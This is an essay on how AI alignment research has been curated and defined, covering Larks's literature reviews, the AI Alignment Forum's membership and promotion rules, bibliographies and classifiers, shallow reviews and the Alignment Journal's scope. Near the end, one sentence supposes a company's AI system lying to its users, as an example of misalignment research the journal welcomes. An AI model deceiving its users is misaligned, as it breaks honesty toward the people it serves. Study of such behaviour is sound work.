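Larks's method relied on published papers, and it was hardest to apply to MIRI after MIRI decided in November 2018 to keep most of its results internal. A year earlier, he had understood that MIRI would do some secret research alongside its existing programmes, but now nearly all of its research would be secret. He found four items by MIRI researchers to discuss, all expository posts or online debates, and wrote that MIRI had otherwise published "essentially nothing" that year.

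He thought there was a serious case for secrecy, because some results might help people build dangerous AI. He did not want researchers to reveal such results to attract donations. If making AI safe required secret research, someone would have to do it, and he could not think of anyone clearly better suited than MIRI.

But Larks did not think donors should fund people just because they said their work was good. MIRI might have had nothing worth publishing. Its researchers might have enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or they might have been doing something they wanted to hide. A donor outside MIRI could not tell any of these from valuable secret work. Larks also worried that if the best research stayed hidden, the field would look unproductive and fail to attract new people.

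He considered several ways around the problem. Donors could rely on the researchers' characters, but only if the researchers were exceptionally scrupulous and donors understood their moral code, and he did not think this was true of MIRI or most other organisations. Major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to others, but he said that if MIRI had arranged this, it had not told him. Donors could also hope that employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas. None of these options persuaded him, and he did not donate to MIRI that year, although he had done so for many years.

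In 2019 Larks repeated most of the argument and said his opinion had not changed much. MIRI's researchers were obviously intelligent, which suggested to him that they at least believed their work was important, but he noted that talented people had spent years in isolation on pointless projects before. MIRI itself reported slower progress than it had expected. Larks gave this little weight because he thought such reports depended more on how keen an organisation was to sell itself than on how well it was doing.

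His suspicion was reasonable for an outside donor, but it was not evidence that MIRI's research was bad. He could judge only the research he could read, which excluded most of MIRI's work after 2018.

### Weak papers and peer review

Larks thought that as AI safety gained money and respect, it also attracted a lot of poor work. He said that many papers amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics", and that conventional peer review was extremely bad at dealing with this. He did not name or count these papers, so this is one well-read observer's complaint.

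Larks understood why most researchers ignored weak papers, since doing so took little effort and upset nobody, but he thought the habit did harm. Poor work could damage the field's reputation and use up scarce funding. Ignoring it also meant that everyone had to discover separately which papers were bad. Several times he had met people he respected who admired work he considered worthless. He had also heard, only by chance, convincing criticisms of work he had respected.

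He still decided to mostly follow the same convention, because he did not want to be the only one to break it. In 2019 he added that he was somewhat conflict-averse. Shah had adopted a similar rule for his newsletter, but for nearly the opposite reason, since he expected his harsh first impressions to be mistaken.

In practice Larks was blunter than Shah about organisations. He said he found the Effective Altruism Foundation's earlier emphasis on reducing suffering above all else absurd and potentially dangerous, and he criticised CSER for years, first for publishing too little and then for lack of focus. The convention mainly protected authors he never mentioned. Readers could not tell whether a paper was missing from the review because Larks had no time for it, thought it poor, or thought it harmful.

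Larks also suspected that peer reviewers could make a good paper worse. In 2021 he praised a paper by Cohen and colleagues about a system that learns to imitate a teacher without doing serious harm in the process. Cohen and colleagues had explained clearly in an Alignment Forum post that the purpose was to deal with mesa-optimisers, trained systems that pursue goals of their own, but the term did not appear in the academic paper. Larks guessed that reviewers might have been responsible, and said the omission made it much harder to see why the paper mattered.

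### Six editions and a review by topic

The reviews did not become narrower when their title changed from "AI Safety" to "AI Alignment" in 2018. Larks still introduced the subject in *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* as research by organisations "working on AI safety". The 2018 edition has entries on asteroids and nuclear war, which Larks included because he thought people who cared about alignment would probably care about them too. Inclusion in a review is therefore poor evidence that Larks considered something alignment research. The tags in the 2019 edition are a better guide, since he marked much of the work on other risks Other_Xrisk, but that tag was no longer on the list in 2021.

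The number of organisations with their own sections grew from six in 2017 to 18 in 2018, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. Larks said that small donors could make little difference to companies like these. He reviewed their research anyway, which a guide to charities didn't need but which made the document more useful as a survey of the field. In 2019 he added sections on funds that give out other people's donations.

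He also relaxed the rule he had set in 2016, which was to concentrate on published articles at the expense of blog posts. In 2018 he included entries for several series of posts, Shah's newsletter (which he called an excellent project), and a modification of the computer game Civilization V that let players research superintelligence.

By 2021 he wanted the review and its links to be enough for someone who had paid no attention all year to make a well-informed donation. He had also accumulated so many conflicts of interest, some of which he could not disclose, that he told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation he reviewed. In earlier editions he had disclosed a few specific ties, and in 2019 he had declined to evaluate two funders because of conflicts. Readers in 2021 were less able to judge where his interests might have affected his opinion.

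Everitt and colleagues organised their 2018 review by problem. They listed the safety problems researchers had identified for AGI and surveyed recent work on each, along with writing on how to think about AGI before it exists. An independent author could appear in such a review beside DeepMind if both had worked on the same problem. Grouping papers by problem can also reveal gaps in research, because readers can see which problems have few papers. Larks had ended his 2016 edition with a list of neglected problems, such as how a machine should act when uncertain about moral questions, but he did not repeat the list in 2017.

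Larks was glad that Everitt and colleagues had also attempted a literature review. He thought it was most useful for its one-sentence descriptions of many papers, which could give academics new to the field a place to start. People who already knew the subject would learn less, because it did not engage with any of the arguments in depth. Larks's own entries often did, but they were grouped by organisation, so a newcomer interested in one problem had to search through many sections. He evidently saw this difficulty, because from 2019 he referred people who wanted to do technical work to Steinhardt's overview, noting that it was organised by topic. In 2021 he also recommended the review by Everitt and colleagues, but warned that it was a few years old.

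## How the AI Alignment Forum admitted authors and posts

Shah and Larks judged individual pieces of work after looking at them, whereas the AI Alignment Forum's administrators mostly chose people. Once they had made someone a member, that person could publish on the site without anyone reading the text first. Everyone else had to write on LessWrong, where a member or moderator could promote a post or comment by moving it to the Forum.

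### MIRI's earlier forum

The Forum took over part of this arrangement from the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had helped to build for research on its technical agenda and related subjects, including work by people outside MIRI. Many of the older forum's first users came from a closed email list on decision theory. When it opened in late 2014, Fallenstein (2014) explained in *Welcome!* that anyone could read it but only invited people could write there. MIRI had not finished writing up several results because explaining why they mattered was harder than setting out the mathematics. Fallenstein hoped that readers who already knew the background would need less explanation.

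MIRI opened the site to outside contributors in March 2015. Christiano had already posted there, according to MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). The plan for newcomers borrowed from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. An outsider could submit a link to something on another site, and the link would become public once two members liked it. People who linked to good work of their own could expect permission to post.

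The site also restricted subjects. In *Welcome new contributors*, LaVictoire (2015) listed general advances in machine learning, existential risk, effective altruism and the philosophy of mind as off-topic unless someone applied them directly to MIRI's problems. When he announced the site on LessWrong in *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), he explained the narrow focus by saying that academics whom MIRI had sent to LessWrong had wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter next to decision theory.

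Some LessWrong readers disliked the rule. An early version barred anything that nobody could yet model mathematically, and one reader pointed out that this could exclude the work of finding a mathematical model. LaVictoire changed the wording to rule out "non-technical philosophizing" instead. He kept the exclusion of machine learning. Another reader argued against that exclusion at length, saying that theory and practice normally advance together. A system that stopped showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics, this reader argued, would help society immediately, and researchers would also learn something from it about controlling stronger systems.

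A MIRI researcher who was also studying for a master's degree in AI replied that value learning on that small scale would probably be on-topic, as would an argument about whether deep learning could learn human values, but not a report on deep learning's performance in standard tests. On this reading, the rule was less strict than it looked, but machine-learning researchers still had to show that their work was connected to MIRI's problems before it belonged on the forum.

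### The beta and the launch

The team behind LessWrong dropped that restriction when it built the replacement. A few administrators invited members for the beta in July 2018. The team copied some LessWrong posts that seemed suitable and asked a few people to write new ones.

The number of posts on the first day surprised readers. Participants in MIRI's summer fellowship had spent the day writing up their ideas. A similar exercise the year before had produced about two posts, so the organisers had expected far fewer participants to finish something. Many of the site's first posts therefore came from a MIRI programme, although the site was meant to bring in researchers from outside agent foundations.

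In the comments on *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, one LessWrong user complained about "explicit status stratification" because LessWrong now marked the posts and votes of approved people with a special symbol. Another hoped that everyone would one day be able to filter LessWrong to a chosen set of people, and that the Alignment Forum would be one such view. The Forum works much like this, since it shares a database with LessWrong but leaves out most of LessWrong's authors.

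At the official launch in October, the team gave members the power of promotion, which only administrators had held before. Habryka explained that the team also imported everything from MIRI's forum and redirected the old addresses. The new site therefore began with several years of agent foundations research and nothing comparable from the other approaches.

### Two ways in

A member published a post directly on the Forum, and the software copied it to LessWrong. Only comments by members appeared on the Forum automatically. For an outsider there were more steps:

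1. The author published a post on LessWrong.
2. A member or moderator happened to read it and thought it suited the Forum.
3. That person promoted it, and it appeared on both sites.
4. The author could then answer comments on that post on the Forum, but could not start another post there or join other discussions.

A member's weak post was therefore on the Forum from the moment of publication, while an outsider's excellent one depended on somebody noticing it.

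Promotion was less systematic than the launch announcement implied. An administrator later explained that any member could move a comment to the Forum, and that a comment also moved automatically when a member replied to it from there. But only eight people could move an outsider's post, and other members could only suggest one. A LessWrong writer had noticed that a comparison of decision theories had reached the Forum while three other posts, which the writer thought more relevant, had not. The writer could not tell whether every moderator had rejected the three posts or nobody had looked at them, and the administrator thought the second was more likely. One of the eight admitted to promoting posts haphazardly, and was not sure they had ever promoted one that they hadn't known about before publication.

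If that was typical, outsiders who knew a moderator had an advantage, and a post's absence from the Forum is weak evidence that anyone judged it bad or off-topic.

Admission was equally informal. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator described three paths. A person could write good comments on LessWrong and have them promoted, attend an event whose participants the administrators thought should be members, or "be someone whose name I recognize because of the AI alignment work". The administrator also had to think the work was good. The administrator found it hard to say what made a comment helpful or insightful. For a while before this, nobody had been paying attention to promotions or new members. The administrator then went through some old applications and approved three or four people.

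### Karma and the planned moderators

A post's karma is its score from readers' votes. On LessWrong, a post that had reached the Forum showed two scores, one combining everyone's votes and one from the Forum. Forum readers saw only the Forum score. A post that was popular with LessWrong's general readers but not with researchers might have a combined score of 70 and a Forum score of 3.

The team wanted the separate score to reflect what technical researchers thought, but it also affected whom the Forum counted as a researcher. Habryka wrote that if members often promoted someone's work and gave it a lot of karma, the software would automatically recommend that person to the moderators as a possible member. This is a sensible way to find people whom existing members admire. However, someone working on a subject that few members followed would presumably get fewer votes for work of the same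 quality, and so be less likely to come to the moderators' attention.

The developers seem to have foreseen part of this problem. At launch they said they would appoint a moderator from each of CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI who could invite members, because these moderators would know the researchers there much better than website designers could. They promised to add the moderators' names to the launch announcement, but apparently never did.

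They carried out something like the plan. The eight people who could move posts included Garrabrant and Demski of MIRI, Shah, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Richard Ngo, who also worked at DeepMind for a time. Nobody on the list obviously represented OpenAI. Moving posts is a smaller power than inviting members, and it is unclear which of the eight could do both. By 2021 an independent board oversaw the Forum's major decisions. It included representatives of major alignment organisations and some independent members. The LessWrong team described the board in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) but did not name its members.

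### What the invitees wanted to read

During the beta the team surveyed the people it had invited, and 34 replied. It asked them to imagine seeing one post a day and to say how often they would want each type. An answer of 1 meant once a year, 2 meant once every three or four months, 3 once every month or two, 4 once every week or two, and 5 a third of all posts. The averages appeared in the launch announcement and again in *Welcome & FAQ!*, with the descriptions shortened here:

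| Type of post | Mean answer |
|---|---|
| New theory typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning work typical of OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations of existing alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal or nearly formal work with a doubtful or peripheral link to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
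| Typical AGI forecasting without special relevance to alignment | 2.2 |
| Interesting technical ideas clearly unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |

The large gaps probably reflect real preferences. These 34 people wanted far more alignment research than ordinary forecasting, and they were fairly tolerant of technical work whose relevance was uncertain. But the difference between theory and machine learning is only 0.2, the team published no measure of how much the answers varied, and the steps on the scale are very unequal. These results are not enough to conclude that the invitees preferred MIRI's style of research to OpenAI's.

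The survey is even weaker evidence of what the wider field wanted. The team chose whom to invite, so it was asking people it already regarded as alignment researchers what alignment researchers should read. Inviting different people might have produced a different order. The team did not say how many invitations it had sent, and those who answered may have been the keenest. The questions also described the two main kinds of research by naming four organisations, so someone who studied robustness at a university, for example, had no obvious category.

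The survey answers also did not determine what members later valued. In 2021, one of three examples the team gave of the Forum's top-voted posts was "Are we in an AI overhang?", which asks whether AI could suddenly become much more capable if companies spent more on it. That is close to forecasting, though members may have thought it unusually relevant to alignment. Even so, the team published the survey results under the question of what content was appropriate, both at launch and three years later. The Forum's closest equivalent to written criteria for inclusion was therefore the preferences of 34 early invitees, along with a rule of thumb that people should post whatever they would mention to a colleague in their lab.

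The same respondents predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day. By August 2021 the Forum had roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or about two posts and nine comments a day since the launch. Several hundred people had written them, although the team still put the membership at only 50 to 100. Most of the Forum's authors must therefore have come in through promotion or as members' co-authors, so the Forum restricted membership much more tightly than publication.

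### The case against a journal

The founders originally argued that a forum would make review faster and more thorough. In 2021, the LessWrong team added that readers could easily link to posts and that voting provided a "distributed rating of quality", which the team compared to peer review. The team also wanted new researchers to find the field's writing in one place, and hoped the Forum would become the field's archive and library.

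The argument about speed is convincing, particularly for a young field whose researchers did not yet agree on methods. The comparison with peer review is weaker. A referee has to read the paper and give the editor reasons, but a voter can skip the difficult section, or the whole post, and never explain the vote. A journal also has to decide on every submission, even one from a stranger, and the Forum did not do this before August 2021. *An Alignment Journal* has since announced a journal for the field that would give editorial authority to a board of researchers.

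An open forum could also have provided the speed, but the founders restricted membership because, according to an administrator in 2021, almost every researcher they consulted before the launch refused to join an open one. These researchers had seen how bad the discussion was on most open forums. On this account, the closed membership was most of what the Forum offered them, because they could trust that whatever they saw there was worth reading.

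### Peter Hase's applications

The most detailed complaint about this system came from Peter Hase, a PhD student who worked on interpretability. In 2020 he began a long review of the subject with Owen Shen, who was already a member of the Forum. Hase (2021) wrote in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* that he applied for membership twice in 2020 and once more before the review appeared in April 2021, but never got a reply.

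Shen knew one of the moderators and asked on Hase's behalf. The moderator suggested putting the review on LessWrong, from where someone could promote it to the Forum. Shen and Hase declined, since Shen could post it on the Forum himself. When he did, Hase could not answer comments on his own work, because a software fault let a post's main author reply but not a co-author. Hase did not learn until that April, by his own estimate about six months after he first applied, that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong first. After the review was out, Shen asked again. A moderator said no, and then mentioned that nobody was responsible for admitting members.

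Hase accepted that the Forum needed a standard, but objected that outsiders could not find out what it was. He said he had got answers only because he knew someone. He thought the Forum was losing contributors it would have wanted. He also feared that academics, many of whom already considered this kind of safety research a fringe interest, would take it less seriously if they learned that they had to enter through LessWrong, a website about rationality. He worried that LessWrong might also draw safety research into political quarrels, because it prominently featured essays by Scott Alexander, a blogger who had become a controversial public figure.

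### Members as curators

An administrator who managed the LessWrong team apologised to Hase and explained that nobody had answered because applications were used as a source of information for occasional rounds of invitations. The main defence was that Hase had misunderstood membership. Every member could promote other people's work, so being a member was "more similar to being a curator, instead of an author", and most people with posts on the Forum were not members. Hase called this a huge shift in how he understood the site and said that the Forum should state it clearly.

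The administrator and Hase also meant different things by a closed forum. Hase meant that an ordinary researcher could not join the discussion directly. The administrator was considering how hard it was to get work onto the site, and thought that a LessWrong post and perhaps a message to the administrators took much less effort than submitting to a journal. The administrator saw membership as more like a place on a journal's editorial board, which is also hard to get. Hase replied that he had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than his post onto the Forum.

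Shah instead compared the Forum to a conference. He said it was unusually open compared with researchers' private conversations there, but its explicit rules were much more restrictive than those for the conference's published papers. He added that outsiders would probably compare it with the papers, and that Hase's review was close to an academic survey article.

The comparison with curators explains the administrators' caution, but not why the right to post had to come with the right to promote. The software could have given Hase only the right to post. Most members also did little curating. One reported having promoted a few comments but never anyone else's post, and the administrator confirmed that a few users did almost all the promoting. Someone who had helped design the system defended high standards but conceded that they were opaque "by necessity", because it was difficult to know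 in advance who would make a good member. The designers had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, but this person thought the attempt was obviously not working very well.

Hase asked whether his own record would be good enough. The administrator said the team had discussed it and decided it was not, at least without more highly relevant papers or really strong references, but added that the team might have a blind spot about transparency (interpretability) work. This work was easier to publish in ordinary computer-science journals than work on agent foundations, so much of it had happened where the administrator, and probably the other moderators, did not see it. The administrator had recently come to think transparency work was more important and said the decision might look silly later.

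This is one case, but the admission is direct evidence that what the moderators had read affected whom they accepted. Hase had no public rule against his subject that he could contest, whereas the critics of MIRI's forum did in 2015. An interpretability researcher could face a higher bar because the people judging the record knew less about the field.

### The rules since August 2021

At first the administrator resisted adding a queue in which moderators would review submissions. The administrator argued that giving feedback on everything would take two or three people working full-time, and that authors who had spent dozens of hours on a post would resent a rejection. On LessWrong, by contrast, authors got readers and comments whether or not their posts reached the Forum. Hase replied that a one-sentence explanation would hardly make people angrier than no explanation. Later in the discussion,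 the administrator outlined a compromise with a queue, a deadline and a one-sentence reason. The LessWrong team introduced a nearly identical system in August 2021.

The team does not appear to have replaced those rules, so as of October 2026 they stand as follows:

- Members post and comment on the Forum without review, and can promote other people's work from LessWrong.
- Anyone else can submit a post or comment on the Forum itself. It appears on LessWrong immediately, and the administrators decide within three days whether the Forum will carry it. If they reject it, they give a reason of at least one sentence.
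- Non-members can still write on LessWrong and wait for promotion, or ask the administrators to consider something they have already published there.
- The administrators choose new members, usually after several existing members have become excited about a person's work. Being a professional alignment researcher is not enough, even for someone doing very good work.

After the change, outsiders were entitled to a decision on each text they submitted, but members were chosen much as before. LessWrong also became more useful to the reviewers, who can see how people there respond to a submission before deciding whether to accept it. They will probably accept one that several members are already discussing, which again favours subjects that members follow.

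Hase had also asked for an acceptance rate or examples of the kind of record that earned membership. The administrators seem to have published neither. They also have not reported how many submissions the queue receives or how often they meet the three-day deadline, so it is hard to tell how much the reform helped strangers get onto the Forum.

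## Attempts to write down what counts

In 2020 Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel tried to write down a rule for what counted, so that other people could check their choices. Shah and Larks had relied mostly on their own judgement, and the Forum's administrators had relied on whose work they happened to know. Riedel and Deibel were compiling a list of research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), roughly AI that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They wanted to help donors assess organisations and give later reviewers something to build on. The first public version of their TAI Safety Bibliographic Database had about 930 items.

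### A test of motivation

Riedel and Deibel required a paper to be "directly motivated by, and substantively inform," the problem of making transformative AI turn out well. It also had to address safety, rather than only making AI more capable, and be written for researchers. They set a quality threshold low enough for anything on arXiv to meet, because neither had the technical expertise to judge which papers were important.

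Most of the difficult decisions depended on the word "motivated". Riedel and Deibel did not require a paper to mention TAI, since some researchers worked at institutions where the subject would seem too weird. But there was far too much safety-relevant work to include all of it, so they left out any paper that somebody would probably have written even if nobody had worried about TAI. Under this test, they generally excluded papers on self-driving cars and included papers on decision theory for AGI. Larks had used much the same test to decide how much credit a paper deserved, while Riedel and Deibel used it to decide whether to list the paper.

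Nobody can observe a world without worries about TAI, so the compilers have to answer from what they know about the people who wrote the paper. A machine-learning researcher soon pointed out that the database had a fairly complete set of DeepMind's papers on adversarial examples but left out two papers from Zico Kolter's research group on proving that small changes to an input cannot change a system's answer. He said many of the DeepMind papers covered almost identical topics, and some followed up one of Kolter's. He worried that the compilers were using an organisation's reputation as a sign of its motives.

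He also imagined a few people at MIRI doing the same research unnoticed by academics. He thought their papers would have got into the database, although Kolter's group had achieved more by getting many other researchers to work on the problem. If he was right, a subject's success in universities made papers on it less likely to pass the test.

Riedel added the university papers for the time being, but expected to remove them at the next review and said that most of the DeepMind papers should go too. That would have been consistent, but it would have removed work that many alignment researchers wanted to read. Riedel also admitted that a layman could see a connection to TAI much more easily when a paper spelled it out, and might therefore overestimate how substantial the connection was. Papers included by mistake were therefore likely to be ones with a good paragraph about TAI and not much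 else.

### How Riedel and Deibel found papers

Riedel and Deibel could apply their criteria only to papers they had found. They wrote to 17 organisations that focused at least partly on TAI safety to ask what they had published, and almost all replied. They also went through the references in review articles and older bibliographies. They had tried consulting experts and following citations, but these methods yielded too few new papers per hour of work.

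A doctoral student with no link to any of the 17 organisations could therefore get onto the list only if an earlier reviewer had noticed their work. Riedel accepted that this was unfair. His only objection was to the claim that the list favoured large organisations, because the small ones were better at answering emails.

The choice of organisations also affected what the database seemed to show about the field. Technical safety papers from the 17 organisations fell by almost a third, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Across all organisations, they fell from 92 to 82. When Riedel and Deibel included blog posts, output appeared to rise from 125 to 161. They based their main analysis on the 17 organisations, whose output they could cover fairly completely, and warned readers against drawing strong conclusions. This choice was statistically sensible, but it limited the main analysis to the groups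 that were easiest to find.

Unlike the newsletter, the annual reviews and the Forum, they kept in their library the papers they imported from other people's bibliographies and then rejected. They tagged these papers "NotSafety", or "AmbiguousSafety" if they were unsure, so anyone could check whether they had rejected a paper or never come across it.

In 2021 Ozzie Gooen released AI Safety Papers, an app for exploring the database. Rohin Shah highlighted it in his newsletter and suggested that readers might prefer it to his own spreadsheet for searching past issues. He believed it contained every article from the newsletter up to a certain date, along with the summaries. If so, it also contained the general machine-learning articles that Shah had never considered alignment research, many of which were unlikely to meet Riedel and Deibel's criteria. Someone searching the app could easily have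 failed to distinguish papers that met those written criteria from papers that Shah had simply found interesting.

### A dataset made from earlier lists

A computer can sort thousands of papers regardless of how famous the writers are, which makes it an attractive alternative to an editor. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Understanding AI alignment research* because newcomers found the field hard to navigate. They complained that earlier catalogues, including Shah's newsletter and Riedel and Deibel's collection, missed relevant sources and went out of date, and they described their own analysis as unbiased.

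The dataset contained 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 707 alignment papers from arXiv and 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites. It also included 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 papers and reports from elsewhere, and 23 books. The analysis used only the Forum posts and arXiv papers because they were the largest sources and had a consistent format.

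They took every post on the Forum except event announcements, so for them anything else the Forum had published counted as alignment research. For arXiv papers, they started with Riedel and Deibel's bibliography. They then added papers from Larks's 2021 review, a resource list kept by Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, and the Alignment Newsletter, plus some they had found themselves. Finally, they removed papers that were "not about AI alignment research", but did not define the term.

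Earlier curators had therefore supplied most of the sources for the examples. A paper that Shah put in the newsletter in 2018 could appear in AI Safety Papers and again in this dataset. Someone who found it in all three places might think that three groups had independently judged it to be alignment research, when the later two had copied Shah. If the early lists had overlooked a university group, the later ones probably would too.

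To sort the texts, Kirchner and colleagues used a language model that turns a title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. (Forum posts often have no abstract, so they used the first few paragraphs.) A second program then divided the texts into groups. It starts with a chosen number of central points, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its texts and repeats the process until the groups stop changing. Kirchner and colleagues chose five groups and named them after looking at who had written most in each:

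| Group | Subject | Items | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts for reasoning about AI | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154) |
| Value alignment | Inferring human preferences and stopping AI from acting against them | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20) |
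| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | Sergey Levine (55) |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) |

The groups add up to 3,201 items, which is 356 more than the Forum posts and arXiv papers combined, and it is unclear why. Kirchner and colleagues conceded that choosing five groups was partly subjective and that texts in the same group might use quite different methods. Still, the groups look reasonable to people who know the field. The researchers also found that governance and the more theoretical subjects appeared mostly on the Forum, and applied work mostly on arXiv.

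Kirchner and colleagues' historical conclusion, that the field began with alignment foundations, is harder to accept. The Forum had taken over the archive of MIRI's older site, so a dataset that includes the whole Forum will show agent foundations coming first whatever else people were working on in 2015. The conclusion may still be right, since MIRI was early, but these data are weak evidence for it.

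The sorting program could not remove papers included by mistake either. Levine, who has the most items under agent alignment, is a Berkeley researcher best known for teaching robots through trial and error. Some of his 55 papers may bear on alignment. Others may be there because the newsletter regularly covered progress in trial-and-error learning, and the program had to assign them to some category.

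### What the classifier learned

Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the number of arXiv papers in their data fell sharply after 2019, while the number of Forum posts kept increasing. They suspected they were missing recent papers, which was plausible because their main bibliography dated from 2020. So they trained a classifier, a program that scores a paper by how closely it resembles known examples.

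They used the 707 arXiv papers as positive examples and 1,679 papers that those papers cited, but that were not in the collection, as negative examples. They trained the classifier on 80% of both sets and tested it on the rest, where it scored an AUC of 0.75. This means that it ranks a randomly chosen positive paper above a randomly chosen negative one about three times in four, compared with half the time for random guessing.

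Kirchner and colleagues called this good performance. It is respectable for a first attempt, but not nearly good enough to decide borderline cases. The classifier did better on Forum posts, which it mostly accepted, and on 1,000 quantum physics papers, which it rejected. These tests are much easier, since hardly anyone disagrees about whether a quantum physics paper is alignment research.

The negative examples may include alignment research that the curators missed. Suppose the early lists include a DeepMind paper but leave out a university paper that it builds on. The DeepMind paper cites the university paper, which therefore enters the training data as a negative example. The classifier then learns to score similar papers lower, repeating the curators' oversight. The AUC would not reveal this, because the test papers got their labels in the same way. A high AUC would have shown that the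 classifier could reproduce the curators' decisions, not that those decisions were right.

Kirchner and colleagues then ran the classifier on arXiv's artificial intelligence section and accepted every paper that scored above 75%, a threshold they chose by looking at the scores of Forum posts and inspecting individual papers. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the number in the original collection. The decline after 2019 then disappeared, and alignment papers on arXiv seemed to be increasing as fast as posts on the Forum.

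Some of that growth was surely real, but the whole arXiv section was growing too, so even a constant error rate would have produced more errors every year. Someone would have to read and judge a random sample of the 4,621 papers, without seeing their scores, to estimate how many belonged there.

Kirchner and colleagues considered whether using only two sources might distort their results. They thought a strong bias was unlikely, because people often cross-posted or announced blog posts, reports and newsletters on the Forum. This offers some reassurance about blogs and newsletters, but not about academics who had never heard of the Forum and whom none of the earlier curators read.

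### "I've heard of it"

In 2023 a reviewer who signed himself Gavin published a survey of live research agendas in AI safety. He included an agenda if "I've heard of it and >= 1 person was recently working on it". He added that his information was probably a couple of months old because he didn't go to parties.

He had planned to cover only alignment, but others told him that this would exclude most of the work, including tests of what AI systems can do and the less ambitious kinds of interpretability, which they regarded as safety but not alignment. He widened the subject to "technical AGI safety" instead of broadening the meaning of "alignment". He left out governance, secret research and the considerable work by academics who did not describe it as alignment.

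Gavin listed agendas instead of papers or organisations, so he could put very different things side by side. One entry was a single person, Victor Levoso, who was studying how models learn with $86,000 in funding. Another was prosaic alignment, which Gavin estimated had about 1,000 people working on it, mostly in large companies. He said prosaic alignment was not really an agenda, and he had to supply the reasoning for it himself because he had not seen any of the companies state it.

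Gavin's rule for inclusion, "I've heard of it", could leave out people he hadn't heard of, and he invited them to make themselves known. The rule also required no evidence that an idea was good, but nobody could mistake it for an objective standard.

The following year's rule was no stricter. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, the reviewers wrote that "the inclusion criterion is vibes", meaning whether something seemed relevant to them. They spent about an hour on each entry. They started from the previous year's list and searched arXiv and conferences for work that had not appeared on LessWrong or the Forum. They also collected every Forum post but reviewed only the top 100 by karma and novelty, so what they read depended partly on the Forum's votes. They admitted that listing agendas left out exploratory research, "anything which doesn't have a manifesto".

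A researcher whose work had been in the 2023 edition commented that it was missing from the new one, and the reviewers put the section back. In the same discussion, another reader wrote that almost nothing seemed to be missing. The reviewers had said that the list was not exhaustive, but readers can easily mistake a long list for a complete one. A correction also depends on the omitted person seeing the review and being willing to complain.

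The reviewers searched more systematically for *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* and spent about two hours on each entry. According to *Methodology*, they collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, everything by about 120 safety researchers, all Forum posts, LessWrong posts about AI, and four other people's lists of links. A language model discarded the least relevant of roughly 3,300 candidates, and the reviewers went through the rest by hand. This left about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The reviewers attributed the increase to the field's growth and to their having looked harder.

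Searching for phrases reduces the advantage of people the reviewers already know, but it also introduces errors. A similar search for the word "alignment" brought in papers about indexing sequences, which the reviewers had to remove. A paper on learning goals from human behaviour, like some of those Shah filed under "Learning human intent" in 2018, might use none of the three phrases. The reviewers would find it only if one of the 120 researchers had written it or somebody had already put it on a list. The reviewers acknowledged that the language model also systematically missed things, and told readers not to treat an omission as strong evidence against a paper or a researcher.

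The 2025 reviewers also tried automatic clustering, but decided that the results weren't very good. Kirchner and colleagues had been much happier with theirs, perhaps because they wanted five broad subjects, while the 2025 reviewers needed about 70 agendas that working researchers would recognise. The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November, so a fourth edition would not be due before the end of 2026.

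### The Alignment Journal's scope

Riedel, apparently the same person who compiled the 2020 database, is now one of two managing editors of a new peer-reviewed journal. *An Alignment Journal* called "AI Alignment" a "broad and often contested label" and did not try to settle what it meant. The journal's founders planned to start with foundational research, which existing conferences served badly. They particularly wanted work that deserved more careful assessment than a blog post gets but that a machine-learning conference would probably reject, for example because it did not improve a score on an accepted test. An editorial board would later decide how to widen or narrow the scope.

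The Alignment Journal has since published a fuller rule. A submission should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem can meet this condition, as can a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. The editors then judge whether the work is correct, improves understanding of intelligent systems, and is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

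This rule is much easier to apply than a test of motivation, because an editor can look for the claim in the paper. MIRI's logical induction would pass easily. AI Safety Gridworlds probably would not, since the editors decline benchmark papers without sending them for review. They also decline surveys that lack deep synthesis, which might exclude the literature review by Everitt and colleagues. An interpretability researcher who discovers something surprising inside one model has to state formally what such a discovery can establish, or submit to another journal.

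As an exception to the rule, the editors especially welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems, even though such studies are usually about particular models. If researchers find that one company's system lies to its users, the finding may matter a great deal even if nobody can derive a general principle from it.

If the editors include papers that don't belong, those papers will probably be mathematical. The editors' preferred topics include statistical physics and information theory, and a good theorem about how networks learn could improve understanding of AI without helping anyone make a system do what people intend. The criterion that papers be valuable to alignment researchers should exclude some of these, but to apply it the editors have to decide who the alignment researchers are. The Forum's survey of 34 invitees had the same difficulty.

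The editors say that their expertise influences their choice of topics. At present they are unlikely to review work on governance, human-AI interaction or cognitive science. The eight senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical agenda for alignment Larks did not review in 2018.

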